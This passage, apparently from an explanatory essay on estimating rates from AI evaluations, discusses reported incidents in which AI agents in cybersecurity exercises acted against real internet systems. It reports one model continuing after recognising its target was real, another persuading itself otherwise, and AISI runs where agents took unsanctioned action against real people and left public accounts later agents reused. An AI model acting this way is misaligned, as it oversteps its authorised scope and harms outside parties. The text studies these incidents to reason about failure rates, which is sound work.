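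The testers had in effect given "connected" a probability of zero, and the models' instructions reflected the same assumption. The models mostly believed the real systems were part of the exercise, but they differed in how they responded to evidence against this. One recognised that its target was real and continued, another suspected it was on the real internet but convinced itself otherwise, and the newest stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

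As with the frozen bridge, inspecting the test environment would have been more useful than repeating the tests. Anthropic lists checking every route to the internet beforehand among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. The six runs also don't give a failure rate, because they came from a review of 141,006 runs in which access might have been possible, and the rate should be calculated only from runs in which the connection was actually open. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the review also missed a set of runs that had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

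The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately left internet access on during a security exercise in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise across seven models, with the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action directed at real people or organisations. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm.

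Ten in 122 is 8.2%, but this figure depends on which models the testers ran and how often. Nine of the ten runs came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total, a rate of 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had one in 35 runs, and the other five models had none in 44. The usual error bars do not apply because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules.

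At best, 8.2% is an estimate of how often these models misbehaved at one setting of θ, with an open connection, no misuse filters and a hard security task. To estimate the rate in deployment, we would also need to know how often each setting occurs in actual use and how the models behave at the others. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings, and that the models are not commercially available in the configurations it tested.
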